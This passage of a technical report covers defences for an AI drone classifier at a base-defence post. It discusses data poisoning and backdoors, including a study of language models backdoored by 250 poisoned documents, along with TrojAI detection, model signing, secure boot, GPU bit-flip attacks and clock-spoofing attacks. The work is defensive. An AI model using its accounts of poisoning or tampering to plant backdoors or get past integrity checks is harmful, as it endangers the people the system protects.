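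The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The pattern also held when the researchers adapted an existing model with extra examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well a given number of poisoned ones worked.

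Five months earlier, the NSA had recommended that developers add clean data to outnumber a few poisoned samples. The experiments suggest that this does little when the clean and poisoned data go into the same training run. Further training on only clean data did weaken one backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, though how quickly it weakened varied with how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

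The post's developers should not treat 250 as a threshold for images. Souly and colleagues tested a few simple behaviours in language models, not vision models, and did not check whether backdoors from the initial training survive later safety training. A detector is usually trained on the same images many times, and its trigger has to work in changing light and from different angles. In the radar experiment, an average site held about 280 images and a malicious one poisoned at most half of them. Those 140 or so images are a small number, but they could make up 5% of the whole collection. The language-model result still gives developers good reason to count possible poisoned images and not rely on a low percentage.

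### Recording where the data came from

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from and what people did to it. A developer can build one, and use it, in seven steps:

1. Record the source when someone collects the data: which sensor made the recording, where and when, and who has held the file since.
2. Compute a hash of every file and sign the list of hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single pixel produces a different code. If the publisher of a web collection supplies hashes, downloaders can discard any picture that someone has replaced since publication. A picture that was already poisoned will pass.
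3. Log each transformation. When someone crops, resizes or flips an image, the database should store the result as a new entry with that person's signature. NSA recommends a ledger that accepts additions but no deletions or edits, so that nobody can quietly rewrite the history.
4. Keep labels under separate control. People who can change labels should have no power to change images, and a second team should relabel a sample without seeing the first team's answers. Disagreement exposes a contractor who marks quadcopters as birds.
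5. Quarantine field data before retraining. The developer can then train a trial model with and without the new batch and compare the two on protected test images.
6. Test the trained model for backdoors.
7. Keep an earlier model, with the record of its data, in case the new one proves unsafe.

The training software has to consult these records every time it runs. NSA advises developers to check the database's certificate at the start of each training run and, if the check fails, to stop the run and audit the whole database. If a contractor turns out to be dishonest, developers can also use the records to find every image he handled and every model trained on those images. Signing the finished model, which the next section covers, cannot make up for missing records, because a developer who does not know about a backdoor will sign the model anyway.

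### Staged scenes

Even a complete provenance record cannot show whether a scene was staged. For example, an enemy could fly a quadcopter with a white band around its body through the post's field of view every week for four months without doing any harm. Labellers would reasonably mark it as a civilian drone, and after retraining the classifier would treat a white band as a sign of a civilian drone. Yet every image would come from a known camera, have an unbroken chain of custody and match its hash.

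Content credentials are signed information that travels with a picture and records its origin and edits. The NSA acknowledges that, on their own, they do not show whether the content is "true".

To reduce the risk, labellers should mark a drone as civilian only when they know who flew it, not merely because nothing bad happened. The developer can also cap the share of training images that come from one place, one week or one object. For web data, NSA suggests trusting a picture and its caption only when the pair appears on many different sites, which forces an attacker to poison many of them. The seven posts could similarly require a new pattern to appear at several posts before retraining on it, although a patient enemy could fly past all seven. Staged inputs that arrive during operation have to be dealt with by comparing different sensors.

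### Inspecting a sample

Nobody can examine a million images closely, so inspectors look at a random sample. If $k$ of $N$ images are poisoned and the inspectors draw $n$, the chance that they draw at least one poisoned image is approximately

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^n.$$

For a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned image, $(1 - k/N)^n$ must fall to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so this takes about $n = 3N/k$ inspections. If 1,000 images in a million are poisoned, about 3,000 inspections are needed, which take about eight hours at ten seconds each. If only 100 are poisoned, the number rises to about 30,000, or 83 hours of work.

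If a developer inspects a random sample of 3,000 images from a collection of one million and finds none poisoned, that is good evidence that the collection contains fewer than 1,000 poisoned images. But if it contained 250, a sample of that size would miss all of them almost half the time. Equally good evidence against 250 poisoned images would require a sample of 12,000, or 1.2 million if the collection held 100 million images.

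The calculation holds only if inspectors recognise every poisoned image they see. If they recognise one in ten, they need about ten times as many inspections, or 300,000 if 100 images in a million are poisoned. If the trigger is invisible and the label is correct, inspectors can't identify poisoned images by eye, however many they check.

Provenance can greatly reduce the number of images inspectors must check when it points to a suspect. If the 100 poisoned images all came from one contractor who supplied 20,000, inspectors need to check only about 600 of that contractor's images. But if they have no suspect and must check 600 images from each of 50 suppliers that size, they must again inspect 30,000.

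### Testing the model for backdoors

Buyers often receive a finished model without its training data. In 2020, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began the TrojAI programme to detect backdoors in such models. Test teams trained clean and backdoored models, and research teams wrote software to tell them apart. The programme's initial scope did not include finding poisoned items in a training set, so its results complement checks on the data but cannot replace them.

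The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best when the defender has a reference set of other models to compare, but it becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that makes the model give a particular answer. If a small patch turns almost any image into "bird" while every other class requires a large change, "bird" is suspect. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the more successful method in the programme's competitions, though it needs far more computing.

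An unreliable backdoor can be harder to find. In one round with language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated clean models from those whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On a set of 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In another round, with models that answer questions about a text, less reliable triggers made little difference to detection. Neither round involved images. An unreliable trigger may still be enough for an adversary. If it hides a drone three times in ten and the adversary sends five, the chance that at least one gets past the classifier is 83%, assuming the outcomes are independent.

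A defender who reconstructs a backdoor's trigger may still be unable to tell what it shows. In a 2024 competition, researchers planted 16 backdoors in an image classifier, and contestants tried to produce recognisable pictures of the triggers. One hundred people then tried to identify each trigger from eight options. Using pictures from the TrojAI entry, which came second, 92% recognised a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 17% recognised a strawberry and 3% an apple. Guessing would give 12.5%.

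Clean models also caused false alarms. A model may learn an accidental shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector can mistake this for a planted trigger. The difference matters more to someone investigating a supplier than to the officer at the post, because an enemy who discovers the shortcut can exploit it too.

Detectors also tended to overfit the models they were tuned on, and changes in training settings could make them less reliable. Before relying on a detector, the post's developers should train clean and deliberately backdoored copies of their own classifier and count how many the detector identifies correctly. Combining detectors from several teams may help, since such combinations did better in TrojAI's tests than those from a single team.

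If a test finds a backdoor, the developer can try to repair the model by retraining it and removing parts of the network. Reese and colleagues report that this can reduce the threat while preserving most of the model's accuracy, but no current method guarantees complete removal. Returning to an earlier model is safer if the record shows that it was trained before the suspect data arrived. However, the earlier model will not recognise drone types that appear only in the later data, so the developer has to train it to recognise them using sources that have passed the checks.

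## Signing the model and verifying it at start-up

A model that has passed the checks on its training data still has to reach the base-defence post unaltered. Its files pass through a supplier's servers, a technician's laptop and the post's disk, and anyone who can write to one of these can replace the files. A signature lets the post detect the replacement, provided that the signature covers everything that affects the model's output and that the program checking it is genuine.

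As with the training data, the developer signs a list of the files' hashes, and the post checks the signature with a public key it already holds. Hashes alone would not be enough, because an intruder who replaces the model could also replace its hash.

### What the signature has to cover

The weights are only one part of what turns a camera image into an alert.

| Part | What it does | What an intruder gains by changing it |
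|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the network learned in training | Almost any behaviour, including a backdoor |
| Architecture | Sets how the software combines the weights | Wrong or meaningless output |
| Preprocessing | Resizes and rescales each image | Images that no longer resemble the training data |
| Label map | Links each output number to a name | Quadcopters that appear as birds |
| Calibration | Turns raw scores into probabilities | Confidence that is too high or too low |
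| Decision thresholds | Set the confidence needed for an alert | Missed drones, or a flood of false alerts |

Suppose the network gives an approaching quadcopter a raw score of $z$ = 2.3. The software converts this into a confidence

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}},$$

where $T$ is a calibration setting that the developer chose using test images. With $T$ = 1, the confidence is 0.91, and the post alerts the officer at 0.70 or above. An intruder who raises the threshold to 0.95 keeps this drone off the display, even though the weights are exactly those the developer signed. Raising $T$ to 5 also hides it, because the confidence falls to 0.61. Either attack changes one number in a settings file, and anyone who later examines the weights will find nothing wrong.

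Developers have a practical reason to leave thresholds unsigned, because staff may want to raise them when migrating birds cause many false alerts. A compromise is to sign a permitted range, such as 0.60 to 0.80, and have the software reject values outside it and log every change. An intruder could still raise the threshold to 0.80 and hide a drone that scores 0.75, but could not hide the drone in this example.

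The parts also need a single signature that covers them together. If the developer signs each file separately, an intruder can combine this year's weights with last year's label map. Both files are genuine, but if the developer reordered the classes between versions, the post will report the wrong classes.

### Signing formats and inventories

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a format for signing models, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in the bundle with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. The bundle can include weights, configuration files and datasets. Each entry identifies its file by path, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*.

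Some suppliers already use the format. NVIDIA reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025. The software is less mature than this suggests. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first full version of the signing library in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* in April 2025, but the package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still classes it as alpha.

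OMS users can sign a model with an organisation's own certificates, a bare key, a self-signed certificate or an online identity service. A self-signed certificate that arrives with the model shows only that the two match, and an intruder can make one for his own model, so the post needs the developer's public key in advance. The signature covers only the files that the developer puts in the bundle, so it cannot show whether someone has changed an alert threshold stored in the command system's settings.

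A component inventory lists the models, datasets and software libraries in a product. When someone finds a flaw in an image-decoding library, staff can use the inventory to see which posts use that library. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that two common inventory formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage but provide no cryptographic verification. A developer can protect the inventory from later changes by adding it to the signed bundle, but this does not ensure that its entries are correct.

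The draft also claims that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version. Sharif is proposing a scheme to do this, so he has an interest in the gap. The gap matters here because when post 4 sends a track labelled "quadcopter", post 1 needs some other way to learn which model chose the label.

### From a key in hardware to the model

An intruder who can replace the model may also be able to replace the program that checks it with one that accepts anything. Secure boot prevents this by starting from a key that nobody can change and having each piece of software verify the next before running it. At the post, the sequence would be:

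1. The manufacturer burns the hash of a public key into the processor. When the power comes on, permanent code in the chip hashes the public key stored with the firmware and compares the result with the burned-in value.
2. The chip uses that key to verify the firmware, the first software that anyone can update.
3. The firmware verifies the bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system.
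4. The bootloader verifies the core of the operating system.
5. The operating system verifies the inference software, which runs the neural network.
6. The inference software verifies the signed bundle and loads the model and its settings.

Commercial computers usually provide the steps up to the operating system. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes two of the mechanisms: Intel Boot Guard, which verifies firmware using values fused into the hardware, and UEFI Secure Boot, which verifies software from other companies, such as bootloaders. The post's developers would probably have to build the last two steps themselves. An easy mistake is to verify the model file on disk and then reopen it to load it, which gives an intruder a moment to swap it. The software should read the file into memory once, then verify and use that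 copy.

Every step relies on all the earlier ones. Matrosov and Pagani showed the consequence on a current version of Windows 11 with Secure Boot enabled. Starting with administrator rights, they bypassed the check and installed an unsigned module that loaded a bootkit, which is malicious software that takes control before the operating system does. The bootkit altered the core of Windows so that any ordinary user could load any driver. An attacker with the same control over the post could leave the signed model on the disk but make the inference software load a different one and report that verification had succeeded.

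### Proving to another post what started

Secure boot protects post 4, but post 1 cannot see whether it worked. Measured boot keeps a record that another machine can check. Before each piece of software runs, the previous one computes its hash, $h$, and sends it to a security chip. The chip combines it with the value in a register:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, h).$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two values end to end. The chip has no command to set this register to a chosen value, and only a restart clears it. Malicious software that starts third can add entries, but it cannot remove its own hash, which the second piece of software recorded before handing over control. If developers extend the record to the model and its thresholds, a changed threshold will produce a different final value.

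Attestation sends this record to another device. Post 1 sends post 4 a fresh random number (a nonce). Post 4's security chip signs the nonce and the register value together, using a key that never leaves the chip. Post 1 then checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the register value with those of approved software versions.

Without the random number, an intruder could record post 4's report on Monday, alter the software on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's report. With a 128-bit random number, the chance that any of a billion recorded reports matches the new number is only about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. The intruder might instead pass the question to an unaltered device of the same type, so post 1 must check the signature against post 4's own key rather than accept one from any genuine chip.

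Attestation needs maintenance because every update changes the register value. If post 4 receives an update before post 1 receives the new list of approved values, post 1 will reject post 4 even though its software is legitimate. The register also records only the software loaded at start-up, so its value stays the same if someone exploits a flaw in approved software afterwards. A post running the right software can still report a false echo.

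### Leaked keys and signed flaws

Most publicly known failures of secure boot come from how companies handle keys, not from weaknesses in the cryptography. The best-known case is PKfail, which the firmware-security company Binarly disclosed in July 2024. UEFI Secure Boot has a master key, the platform key, which controls the lists of software that a computer may and may not start. A firmware supplier, AMI, shipped test platform keys to computer makers and expected them to substitute their own. Many did not, although the certificates contained warnings such as "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of one key, protected by a four-character password, then appeared in a public code repository.

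According to Binarly's *PKfail*, more than 10% of the firmware images in its collection used an untrusted platform key. The affected images dated from May 2012 to June 2024 and covered almost 900 devices. Binarly sells software that detects such faults, but the supplier's own warning text makes the basic finding hard to dispute. The percentage applies only to Binarly's collection, not to all computers in use. The problem now appears largely resolved in new products. Matrosov and Pagani, who work on the same research, reported in May 2025 that the number of affected devices fell sharply after the disclosure and that they had found none among that year's releases.

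Owners of older computers can replace a bad platform key, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, points them to a tool for this. A leaked Boot Guard key is much harder to deal with because its hash is burned into the hardware. Matrosov and Pagani describe a 2022 leak that exposed five such private keys and a 2023 leak that exposed four more and affected 116 devices made by MSI. Firmware released in 2025 was still using leaked keys. That year two more private keys turned up in an update package for Clevo computers, and the researchers found them in use in 15 firmware images for another brand, Gigabyte.

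A product can also be insecure because its makers never chose a secret key. Google researchers found that AMD processors checked updates to their internal code with an example key printed in a public standard, so an attacker with sufficient privileges could forge an update. Before accepting hardware, the post's developers should compare its keys with lists of test and leaked keys, then confirm that the hardware rejects software signed with any of the listed keys.

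Keeping the key secret does not help if its owner signs faulty software. Matrosov and Pagani found a flawed start-up module that carried a valid Microsoft signature. The module used a stored value without checking it, which let an attacker write to memory and bypass Secure Boot. Many computers accept that Microsoft key by default, so the attacker could copy the module onto a computer that had never contained it.

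The usual remedy is to add the faulty module to a list of forbidden software, but these lists can be out of date. For more than six months, the list on the website of the UEFI Forum, the industry group behind the standard, lacked entries that Microsoft's version contained. Manufacturers who used the Forum's list left their customers open to a publicly known bypass. A post that runs only its developer's software can avoid much of this problem by trusting only that developer's keys.

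A signature also cannot reveal poisoning that happened before the developer signed the model, as with the white-banded drones. Red Hat lists help against model and dataset poisoning among the benefits of signing, but signing can reveal only changes made afterwards. Once someone discovers the poisoning, staff can use the signature to identify which posts run that version.

### Updates, captured posts and failed checks

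A post without a network connection receives updates on a removable drive. Since the signature protects the update, the post does not have to trust whoever carried it. But the drive may also hold malware, as the infection at Creech showed, so the post should read only the signed bundle and run nothing else from the drive. It should write the update to a separate storage area and verify it before switching to it. The drive should also carry a signed list of revoked keys, because the post has no other way to receive one.

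An old version of the model keeps its valid signature even after developers discover a flaw in it, so an intruder who cannot forge an update can still install the old version. To prevent this rollback, the security chip can keep a counter that only goes up, and the start-up software can refuse any version numbered below the counter.

Rollback protection conflicts with the advice to return to an earlier model when newer training data looks suspect. Suppose versions 6 and 7 were trained on suspect data and version 5 was not. The developer can sign version 5's model again as version 8, together with current software, and every post will accept it. Posts should raise the counter only after a new version has started and passed its tests. Otherwise, a faulty update could leave a post with no version it is allowed to run.

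Revoking keys is easiest if every post has its own. If an enemy captures post 4, the other six can simply stop accepting its key. If all seven share a key, staff must replace it at the other six, perhaps by sending someone to each. Computer makers face a similar choice with platform keys. Acer used six across all the firmware that Matrosov and Pagani examined, whereas Lenovo used many more. A small set is easier to protect, but each leak affects more devices. The captured post also holds the public key for verifying updates, which doesn't need to be secret. The private key that signs updates should never be stored at any post.

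Revocation by expiry date depends on a correct clock and on somebody renewing certificates. Matrosov and Pagani found an expired certificate in more than 67% of 21,610 firmware images that used one Intel integrity check. They judged that this was not a security problem in itself. However, at a post that strictly enforced expiry dates, an expired certificate could stop the system without any enemy involvement.

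When a check fails, the post can either stop or restore an earlier version. Stopping prevents altered software from running, but it lets an intruder blind the post by damaging a single byte. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised in May 2018, calls for mechanisms that protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect changes that occur, and recover quickly and securely. *Signed Recovery*, a guide to the open-source firmware EDK II, describes one way to do this, in which the firmware restores a signed copy so that an attack cannot permanently disable the machine.

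Buyers should ask which level of the guidance a product meets. The firmware supplier AMI summarises a "protected" platform as one that resists changes but may not fully recover from them, a "recoverable" one as able to detect and repair corruption, and a "resilient" one as meeting all the guidelines. Even the highest level may not cover the classifier. Winbond's *NIST SP800-193 Resiliency* points out that the guidance applies only to firmware and critical data. A model file on an ordinary disk is probably not covered unless the post's developers build the same protection for it.

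For the post, restoring an earlier version is usually better, but that version must pass the signature and rollback checks. Otherwise, an intruder could damage the current version to force a return to a flawed one. The display should show the officer which version is running and why. If no approved classifier will load, the radar and tracker can continue in a degraded mode that shows every object as unclassified. If the operating system fails its check and no good copy remains, the post should stop and the other six should be told, because software that fails this early could falsify anything on the screen.

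### Quantum-resistant signatures

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that most devices now accept, and longer keys would not solve the problem. Nobody has built such a computer, and experts disagree about when anyone will. Replacing firmware signatures is urgent anyway because the algorithm that verifies them is often fixed for the life of the system, according to NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024). A post that can verify only today's signatures may need new hardware later.

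The suite, known as CNSA 2.0, applies to US national security systems, which would ordinarily include a US military post of this kind. New purchases must comply from 1 January 2027 unless NSA or the governing policy makes an exception. Equipment that cannot support the suite must be phased out by the end of 2030, and the suite's algorithms become mandatory by the end of 2031, again with possible exceptions. Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) quotes an earlier edition that set a separate schedule for firmware signing, with the new algorithms preferred by 2025 and used exclusively by 2030. The December 2024 edition omits those dates, but NSA still wants the change to firmware signing to begin without delay.

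Two of the three signature methods developers can choose for firmware, LMS and XMSS, rest on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for a long time. Each LMS or XMSS key contains a fixed number of one-time keys. Signing reveals part of a one-time key, and using it twice can reveal enough for someone else to forge a signature. A key with 1,024 one-time keys would last almost 20 years at one release a week, provided the developer keeps track of which ones have been used.

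Backups make it easy to lose track of which one-time keys have been used. Entrust notes that organisations typically run their signing hardware in pairs and back up the keys. If staff restore last month's backup, the hardware may sign again with keys it has already used. NSA therefore requires that any transfer between devices prevent such re-use. The third method, ML-DSA, does not require this tracking, and NSA considers it reasonable for developers who need very many signatures or who sign from several places.

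The developer also has to check which hash function the model-signing format uses. Maruseac and colleagues give SHA-256 as an example of a hash function that OMS can use for each file. NSA allows only SHA-384 and SHA-512 for general use, although it permits SHA-256 inside LMS. A bundle can therefore follow the OMS specification and still fail the US requirement.

### Memory corruption after start-up

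All these checks finish before the classifier processes its first image, but its weights then stay in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) for days or weeks. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that an attacker can change them there. The attack uses Rowhammer, in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells drains charge from neighbouring rows until a stored bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The researchers produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000.

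Flipping one bit was enough to ruin a classifier. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number, in which five bits hold an exponent. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies an ordinary small weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277 and dominates the calculation.

One bit flip reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%, and a different flip reduced it to 0.02%. Four other classifiers also fell to 0.12% or less, about what random guessing among 1,000 categories would give. Flips in the less significant part of a weight had almost no effect, leaving ResNet50 at 80.24%. The researchers tried 50 positions in memory for each model and reported the worst result, but on average it took only eight attempts to remove more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

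The attack worked only if the attacker could run a program on the same GPU as the classifier and error-correcting memory (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit. On the A6000, it used about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, a small loss for a post that depends on its classifier.

A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC was not enough on this card. Its new access pattern caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards with ECC off. At that rate, several flips sometimes land in the same 16-byte block. ECC can detect two flips in a block but not repair them, and it may miss three or "correct" them wrongly. With ECC on, the A6000 had an unrepairable error about once an hour, and each one disabled the GPU until a reset. *GPUThor* also used such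 errors to take full control of the host computer. It did not repeat the accuracy experiment, but an intruder with that control could change thresholds directly.

NVIDIA responded with broader advice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, NVIDIA advises owners to combine ECC with an IOMMU (hardware that limits which parts of the computer's main memory the GPU can reach) and to monitor memory errors and unexpected resets. NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. Lin and colleagues report that their attack succeeded with the IOMMU on when it used an error that ECC had missed, but they found only one such error on the ECC-protected card. The researchers plan to release the attack code on 15 November, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*,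 so owners have little time to prepare.

The post is less exposed than a shared cloud computer because strangers do not run programs on its GPU. A supplier's video software might run there, so the developers should keep everything except the classifier off that GPU. The choice of card also matters, since GPUThor reports no bit flips on the newer cards tested or on those with other types of memory.

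The post can also test the loaded model while it runs. Classifying ten known images every few minutes would quickly expose a ruined model. Researchers have also used bit flips to plant backdoors, which this test could miss. The software should therefore also hash the weights in GPU memory at intervals and compare each hash with one taken just after start-up. Hashing a model the size of ResNet50, which has about 50 megabytes of weights, takes a tenth of a second at 500 megabytes per second. If the hashes differ, reloading the verified file repairs the model, but staff still have to find out whether a failing memory chip or a hostile program changed the weights.

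## Protecting clocks and timestamps

If its clock is wrong, the base-defence post will miscalculate a drone's position, even with verified software and an intact model. The post uses time in two ways, one of which tolerates much larger errors than the other.

Locating a radio transmitter requires more accurate clocks. When two posts pick up the same transmission from a drone, the difference between its arrival times shows how much closer the drone is to one post than to the other. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so a clock error of 1 microsecond changes this path difference by 300 metres. The resulting error in position can be larger. If the posts are 3 kilometres apart and the drone is far out at right angles to the line between them, a 300-metre error turns the estimated bearing by about 300/3,000 = 0.1 radians, or six degrees. At a range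 of 10 kilometres, the drone then appears about a kilometre from its true position.

Timestamps are also used to pair measurements from different sensors, such as a camera image and a radar return. The position error caused by a wrong clock then depends on how fast the object moves. If the clock is off by 100 milliseconds, the error is 30 metres for a missile moving at 300 metres per second and 2 metres for a drone moving at 20 metres per second. A clock that is off by one millisecond is therefore good enough for pairing but useless for locating transmitters, where it causes an error of 300 kilometres.

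### How two clocks synchronise

Suppose post 4 sets its clock by a reference clock elsewhere on the network. The reference sends a message at time $T_1$ on its own clock, and post 4 receives it at $T_2$ on its clock. Post 4 sends a message back at $T_3$, which the reference receives at $T_4$. If post 4's clock is ahead by $\theta$ and each message takes a time $d$ to arrive, then

$$T_2 - T_1 = d + \theta, \qquad T_4 - T_3 = d - \theta.$$

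Adding the two equations removes $\theta$, and subtracting them removes $d$:

$$d = \frac{(T_2 - T_1) + (T_4 - T_3)}{2}, \qquad \theta = \frac{(T_2 - T_1) - (T_4 - T_3)}{2}.$$

*Tick-Tock on the Open Fronthaul* (Zhang, Pisanti and colleagues, 2026) gives equivalent formulas for synchronising mobile-phone masts. The derivation assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. Post 4 cannot check this assumption from the four timestamps, because they give only two equations for three unknowns (the delay in each direction and the clock offset).

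Suppose the clocks agree and each message takes 20 microseconds. An adversary then delays messages from the reference by 100 microseconds. $T_2 - T_1$ becomes 120 and $T_4 - T_3$ stays at 20, so post 4 calculates an offset of (120 − 20)/2 = 50 microseconds and sets a correct clock back by that amount. The messages are unaltered, so they still pass authentication.

A delayed time message gives the wrong time, whereas a delayed track is still correct for its timestamp. For this reason, *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a review of clock security, calls timing systems uniquely sensitive to delay. Selective delays can shift clocks by hundreds of microseconds, according to earlier research cited in *Breaking Precision Time* (Soomro and Anwar, 2025).

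The delay raises the travel time that Post 4 calculates from the usual 20 microseconds to (120 + 20)/2 = 70 microseconds. Travel times on a fixed cable change little, so the post can raise an alarm when it detects this jump. It can also calculate the largest possible clock error. If 20 microseconds is the shortest time each way that the cable and switches allow, 100 extra microseconds on the round trip cannot have shifted the clock by more than 50 microseconds.

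The distance between posts provides another check on their clocks. A genuine transmission cannot reach one post more than 10 microseconds before it reaches another 3 kilometres away, so a clock error of 50 microseconds would produce an impossible time difference. This check would usually miss an error of 2 microseconds, which still changes the calculated path difference by 600 metres.

### Protection for NTP and PTP

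Most networks synchronise clocks with one of two protocols. Ordinary computers use the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which is typically accurate to milliseconds. The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) can be accurate to within a microsecond when the network hardware provides the timestamps. NTP is accurate enough for pairing images with radar returns, but locating transmitters requires PTP or satellite time.

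*RFC 8915*, by Franke, Sibold and colleagues, defines Network Time Security (NTS), a standard cryptographic protection for NTP exchanges between a client and a server. The client first agrees on keys with the server over TLS, the protocol that secures websites, and then uses them to authenticate the time messages.

PTP is harder to protect. Its designers assumed closed, trusted networks, and many networks still run it without authentication. PTP devices choose their reference clock by comparing the clock quality that each one advertises, so a hostile device can become the reference by advertising false quality. *TIMESAFE* (Groen, Di Valerio and colleagues, 2024) reports that when this happened in mobile-network equipment, the clocks gradually drifted apart, service deteriorated, and the base station crashed.

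| Protection | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NTS, for NTP | Authenticated server and time messages | Delayed packets |
| PTP's 2008 authentication extension | A check code computed with a shared key | Delayed packets, and forgery by anyone who obtains the key |
| MACsec | Protection on each cable between neighbouring devices | Delay or falsification by a compromised switch |
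| IPsec | A protected channel between two devices | Delayed packets, and extra work for every additional receiver |
| Delayed disclosure of keys | Receivers hold only expired keys | A short wait before a receiver can check a message |

The 2019 edition of the PTP standard has a broader security framework, but the correction field remains hard to protect. Switches record in this field how long a packet waited inside them, so that the receiver can subtract the wait. Because the switches change the field, a code that the sender computes cannot cover its final value. The field stays unprotected unless every switch holds a key and computes a new code. Soomro and Anwar cite work in which attackers inserted false corrections without breaking any protocol rule. False corrections can also leave the calculated travel time unchanged, so the alarm on travel time is no substitute for protecting the field.

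Sharing one key among all seven posts is as risky for time messages as for tracks. Separate keys confine the damage from a captured post but make the reference clock protect each message seven times. With delayed disclosure, the sender computes each check code with a key that it publishes only later. The keys form a chain in which

$$K_i = F(K_{i+1}),$$

where $F$ is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A receiver can confirm that a newly published key belongs to the chain by applying $F$ and comparing the result with the previous key, but it cannot work out the next one. An enemy who reads post 4's memory therefore finds only keys that have expired.

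Authentication also adds delay, which matters only when it distorts the time measurement. If processing adds 10 microseconds in one direction after the sender has recorded its timestamp, it shifts the clock by 5 microseconds, as an attacker's delay would. A delay that varies with network load is worse because it can't be calibrated out. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that a device apply each time message at once, check it when the key arrives, and undo its effect if the check fails. They report that clocks on a test network stayed accurate to within a microsecond, with minimal overhead. The post's developers should measure clock offsets with authentication on and off, because results from a mobile network may not apply to theirs.

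None of these protections works if the adversary controls the computer that keeps the time. Soomro and Anwar altered the readings that the Linux operating system passed to its PTP software. This let them produce a constant error, a growing error or random jitter without changing any network packets. Secure boot makes this attack harder, and comparing the computer's clock with an external one can reveal it.

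### DEJAVU: old data with new timestamps

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) measures how wrong timestamps affect machine-learning perception. The attack it describes, DEJAVU, changes only when images and laser scans appear to have been recorded, leaving their content unaltered. The evidence comes from road vehicles that combine a camera with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

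These systems assume that clock synchronisation is secure, that each sensor's computer timestamps its data correctly, and that the messaging software carries only genuine, fresh data. DEJAVU requires only one of these assumptions to be false. The attacker must already have access to the vehicle's internal network, for example through its diagnostic port, a software flaw or a dishonest supplier, and must know a good deal about the sensors and the network.

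To measure the effect, the researchers used two public collections of driving recordings, KITTI from Karlsruhe and nuScenes from Boston and Singapore. They delayed the data from one or both sensors by up to five frames and ran published models on it without retraining them. A frame is one image or one complete scan, and lasts about a tenth of a second in KITTI.

| Task, model and recordings | Delay | Fall in accuracy |
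|---|---|---|
| Car detection, MVXNet, KITTI | LiDAR, one frame | 88.5% (from 84.1 to 9.7) |
| Pedestrian detection, MVXNet, KITTI | LiDAR, one frame | 60.9% (from 87.6 to 34.2) |
| Car detection, BEVFusion, nuScenes | Camera, one frame | 7.4% |
| Car detection, BEVFusion, nuScenes | LiDAR, one frame | 65.6% (from 88.8 to 30.5) |
| Car detection, BEVFusion, nuScenes | Both, one frame | 89.2% (from 88.8 to 9.6) |
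| Car tracking, MMF-JDT, KITTI | Camera, three frames | 73% |
| Car tracking, MMF-JDT, KITTI | Both, the same five frames | 1.4% |
| Car tracking, MMF-JDT, KITTI | Both, random delays | 60.5% |

The detectors depended mainly on LiDAR, and delaying the camera hardly affected MVXNet. The tracker depended more on the camera, perhaps because images make it easier to recognise the same car from one frame to the next. The accuracy measure counts a box only if it closely fits the object's current position, so a slightly outdated box can count as a miss. In the examples shown, some objects disappeared, but other boxes moved to where the objects had been a moment earlier. The 88.5% fall therefore does not mean that the software lost sight of nearly nine cars in ten.

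The researchers also built a test bench to see whether an attacker could cause such misalignment on real network equipment. Two small computers replayed KITTI images and scans, a third fused them, and a fourth sent no sensor data. The fourth computer advertised itself as the best clock, became the PTP reference and repeatedly set the time back by 0.2 seconds. The fusion software then accepted images and scans from different moments. The accuracy losses in the table come from delays that the researchers imposed on the recordings, not from the test bench.

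In a separate test, the open-source driving software Autoware drove a car through a simulated district of Tokyo while receiving old LiDAR scans with fresh timestamps. In one run the car missed an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed.

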